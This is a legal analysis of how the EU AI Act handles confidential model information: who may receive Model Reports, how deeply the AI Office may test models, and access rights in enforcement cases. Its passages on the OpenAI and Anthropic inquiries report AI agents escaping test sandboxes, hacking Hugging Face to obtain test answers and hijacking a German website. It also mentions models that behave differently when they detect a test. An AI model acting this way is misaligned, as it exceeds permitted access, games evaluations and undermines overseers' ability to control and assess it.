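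The developer may be able to object before the AI Office sends anything. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), a Dutch electricity company did not want to give the Commission a gas contract, because the Commission would normally pass it to the Dutch authorities. The Dutch state part-owned another of the company's gas suppliers, which could have used the terms in negotiations. The Court of Justice rejected the company's appeal, but held that if a company objects to the Commission sharing a document with national authorities, the Commission must give a reasoned decision and let the company challenge that decision in court before sharing the document.

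That was a competition case, but the problem could easily arise with AI. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral AI, so an American developer might not want its training methods to reach a French ministry. A serious objection would also be hard to resolve within 30 days.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Equality bodies and data protection authorities have their own right to seek documentation under Article 77, which the European Union rewrote in July 2026. Before then, they could ask companies directly for documentation created under the Act, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. That right covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

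The new version covers "any information or documentation" and no longer mentions Annex III, but the request now goes to the market surveillance authority. That authority must grant access without undue delay, first obtaining the material from the system's provider or user where necessary. The requesting body must need the information to fulfil its mandate, and Article 78 applies to whatever it receives. The body also keeps any powers it has under other laws, so a data protection authority can still question a developer directly under EU data protection rules.

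An equality body is unlikely to obtain a Model Report this way, because national market surveillance authorities do not normally hold one. The national authority would have to make its own request to the AI Office under Article 75(3), and the Office would again select what was relevant. If the AI Office itself supervises the product, the equality body can probably apply to it directly, since the Office then has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority. The equality body would still have to explain why its discrimination case required material with no obvious link to discrimination, such as the results of tests on biological weapons.

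### When the AI Office also supervises the product

The July 2026 amendments added detailed rules on the information the AI Office collects when it supervises AI systems, such as an assistant that a developer builds on its own model.

National authorities receive some of the material automatically. If a high-risk system of this kind causes a serious incident, its provider reports to the AI Office, which promptly sends the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. For an American company represented in Dublin, that would be the Irish authority. The same authority also gets a copy of the AI Office's requests for information.

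Article 75a(7) allows the AI Office to appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor these systems, and requires it to share the results with the relevant national authorities. The paragraph makes no exception for trade secrets, although Article 78's confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive them. The Office may share less under Article 75(2a), which lets a national authority ask it to look into a suspected breach. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and if it does, it must report major developments "without disclosing any confidential information". The authority that made the request may therefore learn less from these updates than authorities learn from routine monitoring.

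Article 75a(8) allows the information to be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The Regulation overlaps mainly with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. According to recital 32 of the amendments, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

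Suppose the AI Office discovers during an inspection that a social network's assistant encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The officials who enforce the Digital Services Act also work in DG Connect, but they could not use the inspection file against the company without its consent. They could request the same facts under their own powers, so the rule would probably delay the case rather than end it. The recital also lets them seek the AI Office's opinion on a risk assessment made under the AI Act, so the two teams may find it easier to share conclusions than documents.

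No equivalent rule covers information about models. Article 75a(8) applies only to information collected under Article 75a, which deals with AI systems. The European Commission's July 2026 procedural rules restrict how an accused provider's lawyers may use documents from the case file, but do not place a similar limit on the Commission. The limit in Article 75a(8) could therefore apply to a fact about a model's training if officials learned it while inspecting an AI assistant, but not if they read the same fact in a Model Report. The recital's consent condition is broader because it refers to all information obtained under either law, but a recital can only help interpret a law, not create a binding rule.

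More general rules place some limits on how authorities handle model information. A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, and Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Competition law suggests how a court might treat other uses of the information. In *Spanish banks* (C-67/91, 1992), the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information collected by the Commission as evidence in their own cases. They did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", however, and could treat the information as a reason to open an investigation and gather their own evidence.

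That case is an imperfect precedent for AI models because the regulation involved expressly limited how information could be used. But the Court also relied on professional secrecy and the rights of the defence, both of which the AI Office must respect. A court would probably not let the Commission use a Model Report as direct evidence in an unrelated case, though it might well let the Commission open a case because of the report.

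### Regulators outside the EU

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and Member States to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries. The exchange must be necessary, comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and be covered by a bilateral or multilateral arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

No such arrangement with the United Kingdom or the United States for AI models appears to be public. Ordinary cooperation agreements are easier to find. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a memorandum of May 2026 under which the two countries' AI institutes share insights, research findings and testing practices. A similar EU agreement would let officials compare methods, but would satisfy Article 78(5) only if it also guaranteed the protection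 of company secrets. A fuller arrangement exists in medicines regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration has been able since 2017 to share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, with EU regulators under a formal confidentiality commitment.

The words "regulatory authorities" create another obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, it receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. A strict reading of Article 78(5) would exclude the institute and the comparable testing centre in the US Department of Commerce. A broader reading could include any public body that helps to oversee AI, but the Commission would take a legal risk by sending a Model Report on that basis.

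The developer's own government may also object. The Indian Express mentions reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. A developer under such pressure would not want the Commission to send its report to Britain. If the developer did consent, its own trade secrets would no longer be a reason to refuse, but the Commission would still have to consider public security and anyone else's secrets. Competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic routinely ask companies for this kind of consent, known as a waiver, when they investigate the same merger.

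### Parliament, the Ombudsman and the auditors

The European Parliament supervises the Commission politically, but the AI Act gives its members no right to read a Model Report. The Commission must answer their questions, but it will leave secrets out of its written answers because it publishes them.

The 2010 framework agreement between Parliament and the Commission provided for the transfer of confidential information that Parliament needed for its work. It required both institutions to protect business secrets and left disagreements to their presidents. The usual safeguards include closed meetings and secure reading rooms. In January 2021, for example, members could read only a redacted version of the Commission's vaccine contract with CureVac, under supervision. A Model Report would probably get similar treatment.

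Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry into suspected breaches or poor administration of EU law. The committee can demand documents from the Commission, but the 1995 rules on these inquiries let the Commission refuse for reasons of secrecy or public or national security. If a committee investigated whether the AI Office had ignored a warning, the documents it could see would therefore depend partly on what the Commission considered secret.

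The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has stronger rights of inspection. The Commission must provide the information and files an inquiry requires, and since 2008 it has been unable to refuse on grounds of secrecy. Special handling rules apply to classified documents. If a journalist complained that the Commission had wrongly withheld a Model Report, the Ombudsman's staff could read it and judge whether the Commission's reasons were sound, but they could not show it to the journalist or order its release. The Ombudsman can only recommend a solution and publicly criticise the Commission if it refuses.

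The European Court of Auditors examines how the EU spends its money and whether it manages that money well. Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the institutions to send the Court any document necessary for that task. Auditors examining the AI Office might check how quickly its staff review Model Reports, and could reasonably want to see a sample of reports with the reviewers' notes. They would have less reason to examine the details of a developer's safety measures. Article 339 of the same treaty binds the auditors to secrecy, as it does Commission officials.

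The auditors may not receive documents even when they have a clear right to them. For a 2022 report on COVID-19 vaccine purchases, they asked the Commission for information about its preliminary negotiations with Pfizer, including the timing and records of the talks. The Commission provided none. The auditors noted this in their published report, but they cannot fine an institution that does not cooperate.

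### Companies that build on the model

Downstream providers get their information from the model's developer, not from the AI Office, and have no right to the Model Report. Article 53(1)(b) entitles them to enough documentation to integrate the model and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, its acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the size and format of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data.

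Under the Code of Practice, signatories publish contact details for these requests. If a downstream provider needs further information to integrate the model or comply with the Act, signatories must provide it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

The right to documentation does not override the developer's trade secrets, and the developer can require a confidentiality agreement before sharing sensitive material. If a firm breaks the agreement, the developer can seek damages or a court order under the national laws that implement the Trade Secrets Directive, which is a more direct remedy than it has against a regulator.

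Makers of high-risk systems will have a stronger position, because Article 25(4) requires them and their suppliers to set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments expressly added suppliers of AI models to this rule and set the same maximum fine for breaches as for model providers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

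The rule takes effect in December 2027, along with the other postponed requirements for high-risk systems. From then, the maker of the recruitment tool could insist on terms that let it answer the Dutch authority's questions about training data directly, before anyone needed to involve the AI Office.

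## How far can the Commission look inside a model, and how must it protect what it sees?

A Model Report describes a model in its developer's own words. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office check that description by testing the model, and the procedural rules of July 2026 allow it to demand as much access as the developer's engineers have. An evaluation can therefore reveal more valuable secrets to the Commission than any report.

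### When the Commission may test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose AI model. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers any general-purpose AI model, but the AI Office must request information first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It covers only models with systemic risk and does not require an earlier request. A qualified alert from the scientific panel typically triggers this second kind of evaluation, but the Office can act without one.

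The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information from a cement company because the Commission's reasons were too vague. A developer ordered to give access to its model weights would probably make the same argument, although going to court would not automatically suspend the demand.

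Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Office prefers cooperation, so it will probably do this in most cases.

### From an interface to the weights

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. Article 2 of the Commission's procedural rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, is much more specific.

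| Access | What an evaluator could do with it | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send the model questions and score its answers | The test questions |
| Internal access | Test versions that customers cannot use, such as one without safety filters | Unreleased capabilities |
| Source code | Check how the software trains, runs or filters the model | Engineering methods |
| Model weights | Run or retrain the model independently of the developer's service | The model itself |
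| Hosting infrastructure | Check the defences against theft | The layout of those defences |
| System state | Read and change the model's internal calculations as it works | Details of its design |

The regulation does not define "internal access", so the second row is only a likely reading. The list is also open-ended, since access may include "all levels of access granted to employees" but is not limited to them.

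Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Testing it through the public API might show only that the safety filter works. Testing a version without the filter would show whether the model itself can help. With the weights, evaluators could also retrain the model, as someone who stole it might, and see how easily this removes its refusals. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. With access to the system state, evaluators could look for signs of that detection and try to suppress them.

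A provider's objection that an implementing regulation cannot create powers missing from the Act would look weak, because the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad and source code is only an example. The Commission also signalled its intentions early. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the draft rules covered weights, hosting infrastructure and system state, and the final text kept all three.

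The Commission can have access to a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. Its decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Evaluators could often work on the developer's own servers, so the Commission would not have to store a file that was very expensive to produce. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The decision can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a connection too slow for thousands of test questions would not be enough.

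### Switching off the logs

Providers usually log how people use their models. During an evaluation, those logs would show the provider the AI Office's questions, from which it could work out which danger the Office suspected. The provider could train the model on the test or treat the Office's account differently from a customer's. Article 2(3) therefore allows the Commission to require providers to disable logging that could track or record its access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

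Logs also help a developer notice an intruder. If someone stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the developer might never learn what the thief had done. Without logs, the developer would also have no record of its own to use in disputing the Commission's results. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise, such as recording when someone connects and how much data leaves the system, but not the questions or answers. Such a compromise seems sensible for tests that involve weights.

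### Does "strictly necessary" cover models?

Article 78(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows authorities to request only what is "strictly necessary" both for assessing "the risk posed by AI systems" and for using their powers under the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation.

The Act's definitions, in AGORA's copy, treat models and AI systems separately. The AI Office could therefore argue that a limit on assessing "AI systems" does not cover its requests about models. A provider could argue from the same wording that data about a model is never strictly necessary for assessing a system, so the Office may not request it at all, but that reading would make Articles 91 and 92 pointless.

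The better reading is that the limit binds requests about models, because the AI Office makes them in exercising its powers under the Act. Articles 53 and 55 apply Article 78 to model documentation without excluding its second paragraph. The procedural rules also apply Article 78(2), with any necessary changes, to outside experts who evaluate models. It would be odd for the limit to bind those experts but not the authority that appointed them. The wording is probably awkward because the Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

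Even if a court disagreed, the general EU principle of proportionality would still apply. But "strictly necessary" is a more demanding test than Article 2's "appropriate", because access fails it if a less intrusive form would have been enough. For example, the Office can use the API to find out how a chatbot answers teenagers who mention self-harm, and has no obvious need for the weights.

An essay on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act sets too high a bar for regulators because it leaves "strictly necessary" undefined. Providers will be able to dispute what the phrase means. But the essay treats it as a condition for disclosing information, whereas Article 78(2) uses it to limit what authorities may request. The phrase does not stop authorities from using or sharing information they have lawfully obtained.

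### Deletion, and ten years of records

Regulators must delete data once it has served its purpose, but providers keep much of the same material for years. Signatories keep their Model Documentation for ten years, and Article 54 requires the EU representative of a provider based outside the EU to keep a copy of the technical documentation for the same period. The AI Office can therefore delete its copy and ask for another if it needs one, but the public cannot request the document from the Office in the meantime.

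Early deletion does not work for the Office's own test results. If the provider had to switch off its logs, the Commission and its experts may have the only record of the model's outputs, and deleting it too early would make the evaluation impossible to check. The Office also has good reason to wait because the Commission's rules allow fines up to five years after an infringement ends. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

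Keeping old data for comparison is harder to justify. An evaluator in 2028 may want to know how a developer's models have changed since 2026, and would need the original answers as well as the scores. If the Commission asked for access to check one model's compliance, that purpose may have ended by then. If it asked for access to monitor how a systemic risk develops, that purpose would support longer storage. Article 78(2) also makes deletion subject to other applicable law, and EU rules on historical archives require the institutions to preserve some of their records.

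### Outside evaluators

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a public procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Article 3 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests and must remain independent throughout the appointment.

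A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic ban would be hard to apply because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that make them. But the Commission has to judge how much a past client might influence an expert, and a developer might worry just as much about the expert's work for its rivals.

The rules on secrecy are firmer:

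- Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, adequate information security protocols. A professor could presumably rely on a university's secure facility.
- The expert commits to maintaining those protocols and to protecting sensitive information in accordance with Article 78.
- The expert must comply with Article 339 of the Treaty. For evaluators, this removes the doubt about whether that article's duty of professional secrecy reaches outside contractors.
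- Article 78(2) applies to the expert too, so they must collect only what they need, secure it and delete it afterwards.

The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain adequate safeguards or whose independence comes into serious doubt. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. An objection that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria justifies dismissal only if it proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". Dismissal ends the expert's access but does not recover a copy they have already lost. The procedural rules set no fine for the expert, so any financial penalty would have to come from the contract or other law.

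### Sending the files

Article 14 of the same rules requires people to exchange documents with the Commission digitally. Each document needs a qualified electronic signature, which shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature does not encrypt the contents, so confidentiality depends on the channel. The Commission may publish technical specifications for that channel, but the regulation does not name a platform. In exceptional circumstances, people may send documents by registered mail, or deliver them by hand if mail is impossible too.

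The Commission treats a file as not received if it is unusable, if its signature cannot be verified or if it contains malware. It must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it. The malware condition could cause trouble in evaluations of hacking ability, where the evidence may include working attack code that a model wrote. For information that arrives in real time through an API, the Commission decides the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to suggest an alternative.

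These rules cover evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, but they do not clearly cover a routine Model Report. The Code of Practice requires providers to share that report through a public link or a secure channel specified by the AI Office. The Commission's competition department already receives confidential filings through EU Send Web, an encrypted platform that would be an obvious choice for model documentation.

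### The Commission's own defences

Article 78(2) requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" but sets no technical standard. The Act does not require the Commission to protect its copy of a developer's secrets as well as the developer does.

The Commission's internal rules distinguish between classified information and sensitive information that is not classified. Classified information has four levels, based on how much its disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or its Member States, and the top three require a security clearance. A company's trade secret would not normally qualify, so most of a Model Report should be treated as sensitive but unclassified, where the need-to-know rule applies. Instructions for getting a model to help with a nerve agent might deserve classification, but that could prevent some of the AI Office's technical specialists from reading them.

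Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 adds general cybersecurity duties for all EU institutions. They must assess and manage their risks, and send CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service, an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

Attackers breached Commission systems at least twice in early 2026. On 30 January the Commission found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attackers may have obtained the names and mobile numbers of some employees. The Commission said it had contained the incident within nine hours and found no compromised phones.

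The March breach was larger. Attackers entered an Amazon cloud account that supports the EU's public websites. CERT-EU traced the intrusion to a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The stolen data included names and email addresses and related to up to 71 users of the web hosting service, of which 42 were within the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies. An extortion group later published the data. The Commission said the attack had not affected its internal systems.

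Neither breach is known to have exposed a Model Report, and the breach of a website's hosting account is weak evidence about the security of the AI Office's files. Still, a list of staff phone numbers would help someone trick an official into revealing a password. The March attack also came through a security tool that the Commission had reason to trust, and rules about who may read a document offer little protection against such an attack. Developers have good reason to prefer evaluations on their own premises, at least for evaluations that involve model weights.

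### How trade agreements shaped access to source code

Several EU trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of software owned by the other side's companies. The clauses are meant to stop a country from making foreign firms hand over their technology in return for access to its market. Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement contains such a ban, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that enforce laws on the public safety of online users.

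Three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (Irion, 2021) warned that these clauses restrict the EU's right to regulate AI. Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam who wrote the study for German consumer organisations, argued that even a law requiring tests of a system's inputs and outputs breaches the ban, because the interfaces are themselves written in source code. The EU would then have to justify the law under the general exceptions in trade law. This reading seems to stretch the clause, since someone who queries a model through an API sees its answers and not the code behind them.

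Irion (2022), in *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*, then asked DG Trade, the Commission's trade department, for five years of documents on source code, trade secrets, algorithms and AI. Internal papers that Irion obtained through an access request became the basis of a Euractiv article, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. According to the long extract in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a trade policy newsletter, DG Trade sent the Commission's digital policy department a note on 9 April 2021 asking it to bring the draft Act into line with the EU–UK agreement. It wanted three changes:

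- to remove references to "full" access to source code, both for market surveillance authorities and for the notified bodies that certify products;
- to specify that notified bodies would get the code only to assess whether a high-risk system complied with the Act;
- to place both under a duty of confidentiality when they received source code.

All of these changes appeared in the proposal the Commission published later that month. This is good evidence that trade officials influenced the text, but it does not prove that the agreement legally required every change. A duty of confidentiality would have been an ordinary safeguard anyway.

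An NGO made a separate request for related papers in April 2023. The Commission's DG Trade withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, arguing that disclosure could weaken the EU in trade negotiations. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission released much more in September 2024, after the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry and the AI Act had become law.

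National authorities must now meet stricter conditions than those DG Trade requested. Under Article 74, they can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Legislators added the second condition after the Commission's proposal. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, wanted to remove the Act's provisions on source code access, but Article 92 still provides for it after the July 2026 amendments.

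The 2021 note could not have shaped Article 92 directly, because the proposal had no rules on general-purpose models. As a result, the Commission does not have to exhaust every other test before it asks for a model's source code, although the words "strictly necessary" may often lead it to try other tests first.

Trade-agreement clauses that protect source code are unlikely to block many evaluations. The EU has no such agreement with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and the British government, not the company, would have to raise a breach of the EU–UK agreement. It is also unclear whether the clauses cover weights. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) notes that the agreements do not define source code and argues that the term can include machine-generated code. But weights are numbers learned in training, not instructions in a programming language, so even this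 reading may not cover them.

Newer trade agreements give regulators more latitude to demand source code. Article 11 of the EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement (EUR-Lex) lets authorities demand it before or after a product goes on sale, for investigations, inspections and enforcement of laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, had warned that the agreements with Singapore and South Korea could undermine the enforcement of EU digital laws. In its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the Commission says they "fully preserve the right to regulate" AI.

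The Singapore text supports the Commission on the AI Office's own evaluations. Critics have a stronger case on scrutiny by people outside government because, as Irion points out, the exceptions in such clauses serve public authorities, not independent researchers or journalists. Countries without an equivalent of the AI Act may lose more. Tech Policy Press' *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that the EU keeps its powers to examine AI systems, while India's regulators may be unable to audit European ones proactively.

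The Singapore agreement's exception for regulators depends on safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, as does the EU–UK agreement's exception for public safety. If the AI Office stored a Singaporean developer's code carelessly, Singapore could argue that the EU had lost the right to demand it.

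## What happens to secrets when the Commission opens a case?

When the Commission accuses a model provider of breaking the AI Act, the provider has a right to see the evidence. Some of that evidence may belong to a competitor, a customer or the victim of an incident, who would not want the provider's engineers to read it. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, deal with this conflict mainly by letting the provider's outside lawyers and experts read documents that its own staff may see only with the secrets removed.

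No case had tested these rules by early December 2026. The first case may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### From a question to a fine

| Step | What the Commission does | Who can read the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or tests the model | The Commission and those it shares material with |
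| Opening | Starts proceedings that may end in a fine | The same people |
| Preliminary findings | Tells the provider what it thinks the provider did wrong | The provider, in redacted form, and its outside advisers |
| Reply | Gives the provider at least 21 days to respond | The same people |
| Decision | Imposes a fine or closes the case | The provider receives the decision, and the Commission may publish it |

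The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so opening them changes little about what it can find out. But opening them does trigger Article 9 of the procedural rules, which prohibits the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained for the proceedings unless the AI Act or the rules on access to the file allow it. The file is the documents the Commission has gathered on the case.

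A Model Report that the Commission received months earlier falls outside the literal wording of that prohibition, because the Commission did not obtain it for the proceedings, but Article 78 still protects it. The difference matters more for notice. Article 9(2) requires the Commission to tell a document's author that the accused company may get access to it, but again only if the document was obtained for the proceedings. The Commission might therefore add a rival's old Model Report to the file without telling the rival. A court would probably expect the Commission to warn the rival anyway, given the *SEP* judgment on sharing a company's documents with national authorities.

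In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The provider has no right to see the Commission's file at that point, because access begins with the preliminary findings. Article 94 of the Act gives the provider a chance to comment first, but the Market Surveillance Regulation rule that the article applies makes an exception for urgent cases.

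The provider's reply to the preliminary findings can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The reply will often contain new secrets, because the best way to answer a charge of careless testing may be to describe in detail how the company tests.

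Article 101 in AGORA's copy of the Act allows a fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must let the provider give its views before closing it, but the provider has no right to read the file. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

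### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Most public information about the incidents comes from the companies involved. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how, on 9 July 2026, an OpenAI agent being tested on its hacking ability used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to find the test answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

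OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, not to Parliament.

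The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another about copyright and summaries of training data.

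The Commission did not at first name the companies that had received its binding requests. In an October interview reported in dpa's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests. The Commission had probably chosen to withhold the names, since a commissioner would have been unlikely to disclose them in an interview if the law required the Commission to keep them secret.

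*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) covered the inquiry that month. Some reports called it an investigation, although the Commission had not opened proceedings.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, including which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. If so, mandatory reporting had not given the regulator a complete account. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

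Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its sources asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

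The Commission has therefore disclosed the companies' names, the general subject of its questions and the fact that both replied. It has not published the requests, the replies or the incident reports, and it has sometimes withheld much smaller details. In September a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which its agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. The spokesperson did not say when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The date would show whether OpenAI had met its deadline. It is probably not a trade secret, but it could be sensitive if the Commission was considering a case about late reporting.

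The companies may argue that the Act does not apply at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. To prove that, the Commission would need documents on how each company designs and supervises its tests. If a court held that the Act did not apply, the Commission might lose the power to demand those documents, but its officials would still be bound by professional secrecy for any they had read.

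### Two levels of access

Suppose the Commission accuses OpenAI of isolating its models less carefully than other developers. As evidence, it cites a rival's Model Report, which describes how the rival contains its models during tests. OpenAI would need to see that description to check whether the comparison is fair, but its engineers could then copy the rival's methods.

Article 8 of the procedural rules gives the company and its advisers different levels of access to such evidence. OpenAI would receive every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the whole file without redactions, including documents that the findings do not mention. Access to those documents matters because some of them may help the defence.

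The outside advisers work under "terms of disclosure", which the Commission sets by decision:

- OpenAI gives the Commission their names in advance, and only a limited number may have access.
- They cannot be OpenAI employees when the Commission sets the terms.
- They may not reveal the documents or their contents to anyone who has not signed the terms, including their own client.
- They may use what they read only in this case and in related court or administrative proceedings under the AI Act.
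- The Commission decides how and for how long they have access, and can require them to read some or all documents at its premises.

The arrangement protects the rival, but OpenAI's managers might have to approve a defence that they could not read in full. For example, OpenAI's technical expert might conclude that the comparison was unfair because the rival had tested much weaker models. The expert could tell the Commission this but could not give OpenAI the details.

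Within one week of getting access, the advisers can ask the Commission to provide a non-confidential version of a document for their client or to extend the terms to another person, such as a second expert. The Commission grants such additional access only in exceptional cases, where it is indispensable to the company's defence. If it considers the request justified, it first asks the document's owner to agree, and it can set the terms itself if the owner refuses.

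Outside experts pose a particular problem in AI because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them move between developers. The rules do not stop an expert from joining OpenAI or one of its competitors after reading the file. If that happens during the investigation or within three years of its end, the expert and OpenAI must tell the Commission. The expert must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents and will continue to keep the contents secret, though they will still remember any good training methods they read about.

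The security rules for these experts are also less explicit than those for the evaluators the Commission appoints, since Article 8 does not require the Commission to check the experts' security protocols first. The Commission can address this in the terms of disclosure, for example by requiring the experts to read the most sensitive papers in Brussels. The rules also set no fine for advisers who break the terms. A lawyer who broke them would risk professional discipline, but an engineer may not belong to a professional body that could impose it.

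### What even the outside advisers may not see

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or partly redact a document even from the outside advisers, but only if it judges that the likely harm to whoever submitted the document outweighs the document's importance to the defence. The test refers only to harm to that party, not to the public. If an outside tester had submitted instructions for bypassing a model's biological weapons filter, publishing them would threaten many people but might do the tester little harm. The Commission would probably have to rely on Article 78's protection of public security to withhold them.

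Whistleblowers fit the test better because they are often the people who would suffer. If an engineer at OpenAI gave the AI Office internal messages about a weak test environment, an unredacted copy would identify the engineer to OpenAI's lawyers, who would be forbidden to tell OpenAI. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also restricts disclosure of the engineer's identity, which gives the Commission another reason to remove the name. The engineer would be safest using the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool, because the Office would then have no name to disclose.

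The right of access also excludes the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the advisory forum, the scientific panel and national authorities. If a qualified alert led to a case against OpenAI, the company might therefore never see the panel's discussion of that alert. The Commission may still disclose anything it needs to prove an infringement.

The AI Office also talks to companies informally, and an accused company cannot inspect what was said if nobody wrote it down. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million competition fine on Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded its meetings and calls with other companies. Notes of the AI Office's conversations with the accused company's rivals or customers could matter for the same reason.

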